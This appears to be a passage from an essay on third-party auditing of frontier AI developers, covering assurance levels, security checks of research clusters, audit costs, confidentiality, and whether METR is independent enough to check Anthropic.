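| Tests of internal monitoring | Internal systems and staff | AAL-1, with access closer to AAL-2 |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | AAL-1 |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | One internal report | Below AAL-1 |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Possibly AAL-2, depending on what it examines |

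No assessment in the table clearly reaches AAL-2 for the security of a research cluster. METR's team at Anthropic is the most likely to reach it, but METR mainly studies the abilities and behaviour of models. Checking a cluster's firewalls and credentials takes network security specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack a skill bring in subcontractors or form a consortium.

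They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about OpenAI's package service would have lapsed on 6 July, when the company put a rebuilt version into use. To keep up with such changes, they would add automated checks between the periodic audits. In a test environment, for example, a check could try to reach an outside address every hour. That would have caught the open connection at Irregular, which went unnoticed for months, within an hour.

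Cost is an obvious objection. In six days at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, to study about one week of activity. That figure leaves out everyone's time. Brundage and colleagues propose automating audit procedures where possible and matching the depth of an audit to the stakes, so that only the leading companies would need AAL-2 in the near term. They also want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research into making the two highest levels affordable. Their answer is reasonable for AAL-1 and AAL-2, since $400,000 is a small sum for a frontier developer, but nobody yet knows what AAL-4 would cost.

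Companies also worry that an auditor who learns where a network is weak could leak that information. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. METR's visits to OpenAI show that much of this can work. But the auditor's independence matters even more when the public has only a summary and must rely on the auditor's judgement.

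SE Gyges (2026) answers no to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

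The point about staffing is hard to dismiss because METR has assessed four developers, investigated OpenAI's breach and placed a team at Anthropic, and still has to review the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. It does not accept payment from OpenAI for its independent assessments, which removes one common conflict of interest but not those that friendships can create.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, similar to the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. These rules are sensible, but the authors have an interest in the outcome because several of them, including three at METR, work for organisations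 that already assess AI developers.

None of these rules would stop a company from ending an audit it disliked. In the European Union, the Commission can now demand information and evaluate models itself. Elsewhere, developers mostly let assessors in by choice. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits from the AI companies they buy from, so that a developer that dismissed its auditors would at least risk losing government contracts.
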